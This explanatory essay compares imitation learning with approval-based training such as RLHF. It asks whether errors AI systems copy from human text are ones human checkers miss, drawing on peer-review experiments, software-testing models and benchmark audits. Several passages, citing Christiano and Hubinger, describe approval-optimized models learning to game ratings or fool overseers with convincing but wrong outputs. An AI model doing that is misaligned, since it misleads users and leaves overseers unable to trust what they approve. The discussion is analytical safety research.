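# Whether errors copied from human demonstrators are also invisible to human checkers

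## Why would imitation avoid errors that checkers cannot see?

Developers can train an AI system by imitation or by approval optimization. In imitation, they collect examples of human writing or behaviour and train the system to produce similar ones. In approval optimization, people rate the system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs with high ratings. Much of the safety debate over the two methods is about what happens when the people involved make mistakes. One argument for imitation is that its mistakes are ordinary human ones, whereas approval optimization tends to produce the mistakes that raters fail to notice.

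A short health article about getting through the winter might contain three errors. It misspells "vitamin" as "vitmain". It gives the daily amount of vitamin D in milligrams instead of micrograms, which makes the dose a thousand times too large. It also advises readers to ask for antibiotics to get over a cold, which many people believe in, although antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds.

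### Terms

Whoever wrote the article is a demonstrator, a person whose writing or behaviour a system learns to imitate. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argues that imitation is a dominant way of training machine learning systems. In his examples, translation systems copy human translators, transcription systems copy transcribers, and object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures.

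A copied error is one that a system makes because it was common in the human material it learned from. For example, a language model might recommend antibiotics for a cold because thousands of articles in its training data did. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong because it cannot multiply has not copied an error. Imitation can also cause errors that are not copied. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* describes a system that picks up a demonstrator's confident manner without the background knowledge behind it, and fills the gap with made-up facts that no demonstrator wrote.

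Human material always contains some errors. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from human examples, lists errors such as pressing the wrong joystick button, taking a longer path than necessary, and missing the puck. It proposes that the robot imitate what the person meant, by looking for a simple pattern that explains the demonstrations as a whole. This suits slips, which are errors that their author would recognise if somebody pointed them out, such as the typing error and the wrong unit. The advice about antibiotics is not a slip, because its author meant it, and a system that imitates what authors mean would presumably repeat the myth too.

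A checker is a person who judges whether an output is correct, and a hidden error is one that a specified checker would accept as correct. The checker must be specified because whether an error is hidden depends on what the checker knows, how much time they have, and what tools they can use. A reader with no medical training and two minutes to spare will probably catch "vitmain" but accept the errors about the dose and the antibiotics. A copy editor with an afternoon and a reference book may look up the dose. A pharmacist will most likely question both the dose and the antibiotics, but may well miss the misspelling. The wrong unit in the dose is therefore a slip that is also hidden, at least from the first reader.

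The detectability of an error is the probability that a specified checker notices it in one review. The miss rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts as correct. Both measures are specific to a checker and an error or batch of errors, so neither can be applied to a different checker without further argument.

### How approval becomes a training signal

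A person can rate only so many outputs in a day, so developers usually put a model in the person's place. Christiano's *Reward engineering* summarizes the idea as training a learner to predict human judgments and then using the predictions instead of real feedback. Researchers call such a learner a reward model or preference model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* outlines a research programme based on learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizing it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. For language models, the usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A simpler variant, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged,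 draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model can also mispredict its raters. If it gives a high score to an answer that the checker would reject on sight, that is a different kind of failure from a hidden error.

Current systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a "base policy", a model trained purely to predict. The practical question for such a system is which of its errors come from imitation and which come from reinforcement learning.

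### The claim, step by step

Suppose an error appears in a fraction *p* of the relevant texts that demonstrators write, and a specified checker notices it with probability *d*, the error's detectability.

Under approval optimization, the training procedure tries out many outputs and the checker rates them. An error lowers the rating only if the checker notices it. Otherwise the output is rated as if it were correct, and sometimes higher than a correct one, since a false statement can be simpler or more welcome than the truth. For example, "Antibiotics will have you back at work by Thursday" is more pleasant to read than "rest, and expect a week of it". If the false statement gets the higher rating, training makes outputs like it more frequent, even if the system has no intention to deceive. Training can even produce a mistake that no human author has ever made (*p* = 0), provided the checker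 likes the result.

Imitation training scores a system on how closely its output matches what demonstrators produce. A system that matches them perfectly makes an error at the demonstrators' rate, *p*, regardless of the error's detectability, *d*. Suppose demonstrators make one glaring error and one subtle error, each in one article out of a hundred. The imitator makes each error at that same rate. Training does not make the subtle error more frequent just because checkers miss it, and a perfect imitator does not make errors that people never make.

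In this form, the claim is only that copying does not favour errors that are hard to see, whereas optimizing for approval does. Copied errors may still be hard to see. The claim also assumes that the imitator is good enough to match its demonstrators, and that the demonstrators do not themselves search for whatever pleases a checker. Advertising copywriters do some of that searching, so an imitator of copywriters inherits what they found.

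### Who compared the two methods

Christiano proposed approval optimization as the cautious alternative to the systems that worried him, which pursue outcomes in the world by any means that work. *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates, for each available action, how a human overseer would rate it after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is hypothetical, the definition can give the overseer hours for each decision, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. This makes the overseer a far better checker than somebody clicking through answers for a few minutes. If the overseer rates carelessly, Christiano expected the agent to be lackadaisical rather than malicious, and people to notice the mistake soon.

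Christiano recognized a weakness: the overseer might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano's answer was that an agent whose internal reasoning steps were also chosen for approval would not look for such mistakes. In *Learn policies or goals?* he adds that when the agent is much smarter than its overseer, the human could evaluate actions together with another AI system. That amounts to changing the stated checker so that fewer errors count as hidden.

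In *Against mimicry*, he says that a system that copies its user has one large advantage, that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but he calls the approach seriously flawed. His example is a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise, the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, which the person never does, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, which raises the error rate from 5% to 100%. The claim that errors enter at the human rate therefore holds only for systems that can do what their demonstrators do.

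Christiano comes closest to making this claim in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He suggests using approval for weak reasoners, because they are unlikely to be able to "fool" the user, and imitation for very powerful ones, because they can copy human behaviour successfully. He then proposes a scheme in which the person performs the task in a way that is easy for the system to imitate, while a second AI system tries to tell the person's behaviour from the imitation. All the optimization for the task happens in the person's decisions, so Christiano thought a "carefully engineered catastrophe" was much less likely.

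*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes the comparison most directly. It considers amplification, in which a human answers questions with the help of a model M, and M then learns from the combined pair, written Amp(M). In imitative amplification, M learns to give the answers that Amp(M) would give, while in approval-based amplification it learns to give answers that Amp(M) would approve of. In the limit, imitative amplification produces a very large tree of humans who consult one another. Approval-based amplification produces a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximize approval. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, especially since the models might game the approval signal.

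He argues that approval-based training directly rewards M for fooling the human into approving, so it may produce bad ideas that sound convincing. How much harm they do depends on how long they take to fail. Everybody sees the problem if a bad idea proves useless on the first trial, but if that takes years, approval optimization will look better in the meantime than it is. He also sees an advantage in approval, because people may be better at recognising good ideas than at having them. A model trained on approval could therefore offer considerations that no human would have thought of. He notes, however, that approval-based training can have the same limit as imitation if the human rates an answer only by its distance from what they would have said before seeing it.

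The most recent defence of imitation, Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. But this argument is about extinction, and the safe target it proposes is "indistinguishability from humans". A model that recommends antibiotics for a cold meets that target, because many humans do the same.

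*Learning from imitation*, a later summary, says that safety researchers favour imitation over direct reinforcement because it reduces specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not foresee. This assumes that a system that copies an expert will do the task as the expert intends, though the chapter warns that this can fail. The claim about specification gaming also differs from the one about hidden errors, because an expert can intend something false.

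Christiano, Hubinger, and Cohen and Hutter all argue from where the pressure in training comes from. None of their arguments needs human errors to be easy to spot. Going from "errors are not selected for being invisible" to "errors are visible" requires a further assumption, which is easy to make without noticing.

### The challenge: selection and common cause

The challenge to this claim is that *p* and *d* are connected in two separate ways in the text developers actually train on. The claim depends on *p* being a fact about human writers that has no connection to *d*.

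The first is review before publication. The author of the winter article rereads it, an editor corrects it, and perhaps somebody checks the facts. They remove the errors they see, which very likely include "Vitmain" but may not include the error in the milligrams. Over many thousands of articles, the errors that editors notice become rare in print, while those they overlook stay about as common as they were. A system that imitates published text learns from articles that still contain the overlooked errors. If the person who later checks its output has roughly the same knowledge, time and tools as those editors, that person will tend to miss the same errors.

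This claim is about selection, so it requires a filter between the writing and the training data. It does not require anyone to hold a false belief, since the author and the editor may both know that vitamin D is measured in micrograms. This part of the challenge does not apply to unfiltered text, such as rough drafts or most chat messages.

The second way is that demonstrators and checkers hold the same false beliefs. They went to similar schools and heard the same advice from their relatives. The author recommends antibiotics because she believes they cure colds, and the checker accepts the sentence because he believes it too. One belief, common in the population, produces both the error and the failure to notice it. Here the connection between *p* and *d* has a common cause, and no review need ever have taken place. It would hold for a first draft or a private letter as much as for a printed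 article. (Researchers built a well-known set of test questions, TruthfulQA, around misconceptions of this kind.)

Different changes would weaken the two effects. Training on drafts instead of published articles would remove the first effect but not the second. Giving checkers more time would also reduce the first, since a checker who rereads the article slowly may notice the mistake in the milligrams. More time would do little about the second, because a checker who believes in antibiotics for colds will agree with the advice however many times he reads it. He will see the error only if he learns that antibiotics don't cure colds, or if someone who knows this points it out.

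The two can also work together. An editor who believes the same myth as the author will correct the typing errors but leave the advice based on the myth, so the myth makes up a larger share of the remaining errors. Editing raises that share, but the myth survives editing only because the author and editor both believe it.

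## Does editing leave mainly the errors that editors cannot see?

If editors remove only the errors they notice, most of the errors left in print could eventually be ones they cannot see. That can happen even if readers encounter such errors no more often than before, as a small calculation shows.

### Review as a filter

Suppose a reviewer removes every error she notices. An error with detectability *d* then survives one review with probability 1 − *d*. If *k* reviewers work independently and are equally likely to notice the error, it survives all of them with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. Three reviewers who each catch an error nine times out of ten will all miss it one time in a thousand, but adding reviewers doesn't help with an error that none of them can see.

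Suppose the reviewers check 100,000 statements. Of these, 10,000 contain a visible error (*d* = 0.9), 100 contain a hidden one (*d* = 0), and the rest are correct. The reviewers discard every statement in which they notice an error.

| Reviews | Visible errors left | Hidden errors left | Hidden errors as a share of all errors | Hidden errors as a share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.10% |
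| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 91% | 0.11% |

Hidden errors go from 1% of all errors to 91%, but how often a reader comes across one hardly changes. That rate rises slightly only because the reviewers discard faulty statements, which leaves fewer statements in total. If they corrected those statements instead, the rate would stay at 0.10%.

A system that perfectly imitates the text after three reviews therefore makes hidden errors about as often as one that imitates the drafts, but far fewer errors overall (0.12% of statements instead of 10.1%). A checker who resembles the reviewers would miss a much larger share of the first system's errors, but fewer than a tenth as many in total. She would accept about 101 of the 110 errors in an imitation of the reviewed text (92%), compared with about 1,100 of the 10,100 in an imitation of the drafts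 (11%).

The mix of errors that checkers can and cannot see matters most when people judge a system by the errors they find in it. In the reviewed text, this checker finds about nine errors in 90,000 statements, and those nine give her no evidence of the other hundred.

Real errors come in more than two kinds. Suppose that detectability starts out spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2. The first review removes half of the errors, mostly the easy ones, and the mean detectability of the survivors is 1/3. After a second review it is 1/4, and after *k* reviews it is 1/(*k* + 2). The second reviewer therefore catches only a third of the errors that reach her, although she is just as skilled as the first, and the tenth catches one in eleven. Software engineers sometimes also assume that defects vary in detectability while inspectors are equally skilled, as in one of the models listed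 in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*.

In this version, the share of hidden errors rises much more slowly with each review. After three reviews, only about a third of the surviving errors have a detectability below 0.1, compared with 91% that are completely invisible in the table. How strongly editing concentrates hidden errors therefore depends on how many errors were nearly invisible to begin with.

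A similar filter operates on Wikipedia, where trusted volunteers have "patrolled" new articles since 2007, usually within a day of their creation. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors eventually flagged and deleted. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day. A new hoax had a 1% chance of lasting a year, but one that had already survived a day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

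This pattern fits the filter model, but a loss of attention would also produce it, because after patrol an article depends on whoever happens to read it. Some evidence suggests that patrol also selected articles by how they looked. Hoaxes that lasted at least a month and drew regular readers had a median of 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, compared with none for those caught at patrol. But hoaxes are an imperfect stand-in for ordinary errors because they are meant to deceive, and the data leave out hoaxes that nobody has caught.

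### Repeating the same check

If a review leaves half of the errors, repeating it leaves a third of the original errors when the chance of catching each error is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People who plan reviews often multiply the fractions left by each review, which predicts a quarter. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that the multiplied figure is too optimistic for a repeated check unless all errors are equally hard to find.

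They write θ(*i*) for the probability that a procedure fails to find fault *i*, which is 1 − *d* for that fault. If two applications of the procedure do not influence each other, fault *i* survives both with probability θ(*i*)². For a fault picked at random, the probability is the average of these squares:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying success rates gives only the first term on the right. The second term, the variance, is positive unless θ is the same for every fault. With evenly spread detectability, the sum is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. In the example with 100,000 statements, one review misses 11% of the errors, so multiplying gives about 13 errors left after three reviews, but 110 actually remain.

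This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other. If the first reviewer misses an error, that is evidence that the error is hard to see, so the second is more likely to miss it too. Real reviewers may do worse, because a second editor who trusts the first may only skim the article. The two reviews are then not independent even for a given error.

### Using a different check

Littlewood and colleagues replace the variance with a covariance when the two procedures, A and B, are different. The probability that a random fault survives both is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of θ for A and θ for B. The covariance is positive if the same faults are hard for both procedures, and negative if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two together miss fewer faults than the product alone predicts. A copy editor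 and a pharmacist reading the winter article might come close to the negative case, since the copy editor is good at catching "vitmain" and the pharmacist is good at catching the wrong dose.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students learned either to check code by reading it or to test what the program did. They then worked on two simulated programs, each containing eight faults taken from real signalling work. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. The researchers used the proportion of students who missed each fault to calculate the share of faults that different combinations of checkers and testers would miss.

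| Procedure | Faults left in Program 1 | Faults left in Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In Program 2, two checks leave 25.3% of the faults, compared with the 19% or so predicted by multiplying average miss rates. One check and one test leave 17.9%, compared with a predicted 21.7%. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another escaped 78% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. A third check would reduce the 25.3% to 17.0%, only slightly less than one check and one test leave.

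These are calculated values for pairs of people who never worked together, and sixteen faults are a small sample. But they show that a publisher who hires a second copy editor with the same training as the first is mostly repeating the first check, even though a different person does it.

Using two different methods is not always better than using one method twice. For a hypothetical program with a different mix of faults, Littlewood and colleagues estimate that testing twice would leave 19.2% of the faults and using each method once would leave 19.4%. Testing twice does slightly better despite the negative covariance because testing is much more effective than the other method on that mix. The estimate is biased toward repeated testing, though, since it treats all faults of one class as equally hard to find. The researchers also prove that if two methods do equally well when each is used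 twice, using each once does better than using either twice. This holds even if the covariance is positive, as it was in Program 1.

AI reviewers show a similar pattern. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to language models and two commercial review tools. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, though he did not vary the setting that controls output randomness. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that readers needed. In one paper he had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. The experiment has some weaknesses. The workshop preprint does not count false alarms, which pooling the systems'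 results probably multiplies, and Litvak had replaced a first set of errors because the models found them too easily.

Different checks also find errors in text that has passed review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes using a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three peer-reviewed machine learning venues. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% of them. The peer reviewers may have missed these mistakes because they lacked time rather than knowledge, and they may have noticed some and let them pass.

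Kumar and colleagues compared ways of detecting Wikipedia hoaxes that used different evidence. They showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked which was the hoax. The raters could read the articles but could not look anything up, and they were right 66% of the time. A statistical classifier was right 86% of the time. It also used the author's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject in other articles, and the links among related articles. The classifier was right 47% of the time when it used only the articles' appearance, no better than chance, because the researchers had chosen pairs that looked alike. They then ran a similar classifier on all of Wikipedia. It flagged an article about "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur, that had been online for almost seven years. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it.

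### Many texts, one set of checks

Language models learn from many publications, but related work on software gives a reason for caution about expecting errors in one publication to be absent from another. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) analyses systems that run two programs written by separate teams, so that one may work when the other fails. It examines what happens when both teams use the same tests.

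Suppose both programs contain the same fault, and a randomly chosen set of tests has an even chance of exposing it. If each team draws its own set, the fault remains in both programs with probability 1/4. If the teams share a set, the tests expose the fault in both programs or in neither, so it remains in both with probability 1/2. Sharing tests doesn't change the average reliability of each program, but it makes the two more likely to fail together.

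Popov and Littlewood show that when two programs are written by the same methods, sharing a set of tests adds a variance to the probability that both fail on a given input. This is the variance, across possible sets of tests, in the chance of failure after testing. If the programs are written by different methods, the added term is a covariance, which could in principle be negative. Sharing can still be worthwhile when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, because both teams can then run a set twice as long, which may remove enough faults to make up for the similarity between the programs.

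The same reasoning should apply to magazines whose editors use the same reference books and fact-checking routines. Even if their writers work separately, the errors that survive in print will tend to be the ones these routines miss. A checker who doubts an imitator's claim about vitamin D may look it up in two such magazines and find it in both, even though it is wrong. Back-to-back testing of software has a similar problem. Programmers run two programs on the same input and investigate any difference in the output, so they miss an error when both programs give the same wrong answer. In the worst case Popov and Littlewood consider, this kind of testing improves each program but leaves the pair no more reliable.

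### Unedited text and imperfect editors

Much of the text that developers train on never had an editor. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a large collection of cleaned web pages by format, using classifiers trained on a language model's labels. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text, and comment sections, including discussion forums, made up another 8.3%. Neither format usually involves an editor or reviewer. News articles, professional non-fiction, academic writing and encyclopedia-style articles, which usually do, together made up 21.9%. The classifiers did not measure editing directly.

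Developers often filter such collections further, and the choice of filter changes the mix of text types. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages for educational value, raised the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and roughly halved the share of comments. Another filter, DCLM-fasttext, selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with the language model GPT-4. It raised the share of comments to 12.4% and the share of blogs to 26.0%.

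A little unedited text can greatly reduce the share of errors that are hidden. Suppose that nine tenths of a collection has been through the three reviews in the first table and one tenth is raw drafts. Every 100,000 statements then contain about 1,010 visible errors and 110 hidden ones. Hidden errors make up 10% of the total, compared with 91% in the reviewed text alone. The errors in everything a language model learns from are therefore probably not mainly ones that editors cannot see.

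The errors a model makes in a particular case may still be mainly ones that editors cannot see. A language model predicts how a given text continues, so a model that imitates well will make the errors of forum posts when it continues a forum thread and those of encyclopedias when a user asks for an encyclopedia entry. The challenge to imitation is strongest for outputs that resemble carefully edited text, which readers are also most inclined to trust.

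Editors also leave in errors they have noticed, for example because the deadline is too close, the author insists, or a false simplification is easier to follow than the truth. Suppose that in the first example editors knowingly let 100 of the 10,000 visible errors stand. After three reviews there would be about 110 visible errors and 100 hidden ones, so hidden errors would make up 48% of the total instead of 91%. A later checker with the same knowledge would notice most of the 100 errors the editors let stand.

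Editors sometimes add errors. An editor who has only seen doses in milligrams may take the "mcg" in a correct sentence about vitamin D for a misprint and change it to "mg". Wikipedia's editors made a similar mistake with whole articles when they flagged 960 genuine ones as hoaxes, though later discussion cleared them. Popov and Littlewood point out that programmers can introduce new faults while fixing old ones, and that a wrong instruction sent to every team can put the same mistake into every program. A mistaken rule in a magazine's style guide would likewise put the same error into every article.

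Editors can raise the rate of hidden errors by adding errors of this kind, whereas filtering alone barely changes that rate. The editor who writes "mg" believes it is right, and so will a colleague who has learned the same thing. If one round of editing introduced one such error for every thousand correct statements, the rate of hidden errors in the example would roughly double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

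## How many errors do human reviewers miss, and how can anyone know?

If an editor corrects 40 errors in a manuscript, we can't judge how well she did without knowing how many it contained. She can't tell us, because she can count only the errors she found. The same is true of any reviewer, so a text full of errors that everyone misses looks the same as a text with none.

Researchers have three partial ways to find out how many errors reviewers miss. They can plant errors in a text and count how many the reviewers report. They can give the same text to two reviewers and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. Or they can recheck text that has already passed review, using a different method.

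### Planting errors

Most planted-error experiments concern peer review, in which researchers judge a paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. None commented on more than five, according to an abstract of the same trial in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

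The researchers mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses they found. One group received the paper as an ordinary submission, unaware of any study, and showed no sign of performing differently. So the low scores probably don't come from reviewers taking less care over an artificial exercise.

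To measure how many errors reviewers miss, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. It described an invented trial in which the drug propranolol supposedly relieved migraine. Reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* returned 203 reviews, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Sullivan's *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?* (2024). The 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17.3% of the major errors, compared with 29.6% for the 67 who asked for revisions and 39.1% for the 117 who recommended rejection. Overall, reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and about 23% of the minor ones. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

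The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. A later analysis of 607 reviewers, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), found that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

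| Experiment | Planted errors | Average found | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 75% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major errors | about 3.4 | 66% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major errors | 2.58 | 71% |

The three results are close, although the journals, papers and errors were different. Some reviews were much worse than average. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment with nine planted errors in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

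These figures count the errors reviewers wrote down, which may be fewer than they noticed. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But this can't explain why reviewers who were content with a paper reported the fewest errors, since they presumably didn't stop for that reason. In the *BMJ* experiment, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported that its randomisation was biased, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it.

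The *BMJ* figures may be too low or too high. The reviewers knew they were in a study and were unpaid, so some may have made less effort. Others searched for and found the published originals, then either assumed the work must be good or guessed that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder. Only 48% of the reviewers assessed were eligible and agreed to take part, and the weaker ones tended to drop out. Those who completed only the first review found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. These dropouts probably account for much of the apparent improvement from the first paper to the second.

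### Does training help?

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a day of face-to-face training, sent a second group exercises to work through at home, and gave a third group no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the home-exercise group found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors, the face-to-face group found 2.96, and the untrained group found 2.13.

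Training therefore helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine errors, but the trained reviewers still missed about two thirds. On the third paper, about six months after the second, the differences had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The two trained groups found an average of 3.37 and 3.18 errors, and the untrained group found 2.71. Before the second paper, 81% of the workshop participants who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

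*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of four trials with 616 reviewers and also found no effect of training on the quality of reports, though results varied between the trials and the estimate is imprecise. It reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on a paper on average, with or without training.

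Longer education may do more. In another abstract published by the Peer Review Congress in 1997, van Rooyen and colleagues studied 286 pairs of reviews and found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews. The researchers did not assign the training, however, and people who choose to study statistics may differ from other reviewers in other ways that affect the quality of their reviews.

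### Errors that nobody can plant

An editor can also use planted errors to estimate the number of real ones. Suppose the editor plants ten errors, and a reviewer finds four of them along with six real errors. The reviewer caught 40% of the planted errors and may well have caught 40% of the real ones too, in which case the text contained 15 real errors. The estimate depends on the planted errors being as easy to find as the real ones. This is hard to arrange, as Litvak found when AI models caught his first set of planted errors too easily.

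A worse problem for comparing imitation with approval optimization is that an experimenter can only plant errors she knows to be errors. She can change micrograms to milligrams in the article about winter health, but if she believes that antibiotics cure colds, she will count the advice about antibiotics as correct. The planted errors therefore include no misconceptions that experimenters share with their reviewers. The miss rates cover only errors that at least one informed person could recognise, and reviewers still missed most of them.

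### Comparing two reviewers

Researchers can estimate how many errors two reviewers missed by comparing what each found, without planting any errors. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer has then found *m* of the *n*₁ errors that the first reviewer found. If those errors are a fair sample of all *N* errors in the text, she has found the same fraction of the whole, so *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁. Rearranging gives

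*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If the reviewers find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Between them they found 25 different errors, which leaves about five that both missed. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 12 errors in common it would be 25, and with 8 it would be 37.5.

The errors on the first reviewer's list are usually not a fair sample, because they were easy enough for her to find. The second reviewer will therefore find a larger share of that list than of all the errors in the text, which inflates *m*, the number of errors both reviewers found, and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the text contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer can see. Their lists do not change, so the estimate stays at 30, although the true number is now 50.

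The size of the bias depends on how much detectability varies. For two equally skilled reviewers who work separately, the estimate comes out at roughly

*N* × (mean of *d*)² / [(mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*]

If detectability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate from two reviewers' overlap is three quarters of the true number of errors. It is too low because some errors are easier to detect than others, and the same variance makes a second identical review less effective than the first. With two different kinds of reviewer, the covariance between their chances of detecting each error replaces the variance, and if it is negative the estimate is too high.

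The formula can be tried on the railway signalling experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed, because the researchers knew that each program contained eight faults. Putting the experiment's average miss rates into the formula gives the following estimates.

| Pair of reviewers | Estimate for Program 1 | Estimate for Program 2 | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people reading the code | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8 |
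| Two people testing the program | 6.6 | 6.0 | 8 |
| One person reading, one testing | 7.9 | 9.2 | 8 |

When two people use the same method, the estimate of the number of faults is too low by between a sixth and a quarter. When one reads and the other tests, the estimate is nearly right for Program 1 and a little high for Program 2. These figures are calculated from the averages of many students, and the estimate from a single pair who found four faults each could be much further off.

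False alarms raise the estimate instead. If two reviewers each list different things that aren't errors, both lists grow but the overlap doesn't. Somebody therefore has to remove the false alarms before the estimate is made, and that person needs to know what is correct. They will also remove any real error that they alone take for a fact, and an error that all three people take for a fact will never be on the lists.

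When two copy editors have similar training, the result is best read as a minimum. A publisher can get a better figure by pairing people who look for different things, but it will still leave out errors that neither person is able to see.

### Checking again with other tools

Checking work after publication also gives only a minimum count of the errors reviewers missed, but it can catch errors they had no way to find. Before a clinical trial begins, the investigators usually write a protocol that states which outcomes they will measure. Some then report different outcomes, often because those gave a more impressive result. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* describes a project, COMPARE, that checked 67 recent trials in the top five medical journals against their protocols. In 58 of them, the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones.

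Even a medical expert can't tell from the article alone that the outcomes were switched. Finding the switch requires comparing the article with the originally planned outcomes, which takes patience more than expertise.

AI systems have recently made it much cheaper to recheck large numbers of papers. Human experts examined reports from one such system, the GPT-5 checker described in *To Err Is Human*, and judged 263 to be real mistakes and 53 to be false alarms. These counts show how far to trust one of the checker's reports, but not how many mistakes it missed. They also depend on the experts' judgment. If the checker had questioned a claim that the whole field wrongly believes, the experts would probably have called the report a false alarm.

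Tests that developers use to measure AI systems have provided two more examples in 2026. Experts write these tests with some care, and other experts vet them, because an error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes FrontierMath, a test made up of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In a May 2026 note in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said that it believed most of the flags were valid and that people would go through all of them.

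The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), followed in June. It lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, where one might expect the most careful work.

SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real problems from software projects and uses automatic tests to decide whether their solutions work. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed an older collection by hand to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was an audit of 138 tasks that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

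That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks on which something seemed to be going wrong. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be faulty. Picking tasks this way would also tend to miss the opposite fault, a test that accepts a wrong solution, because a task with that fault looks easy and nobody has a reason to investigate it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

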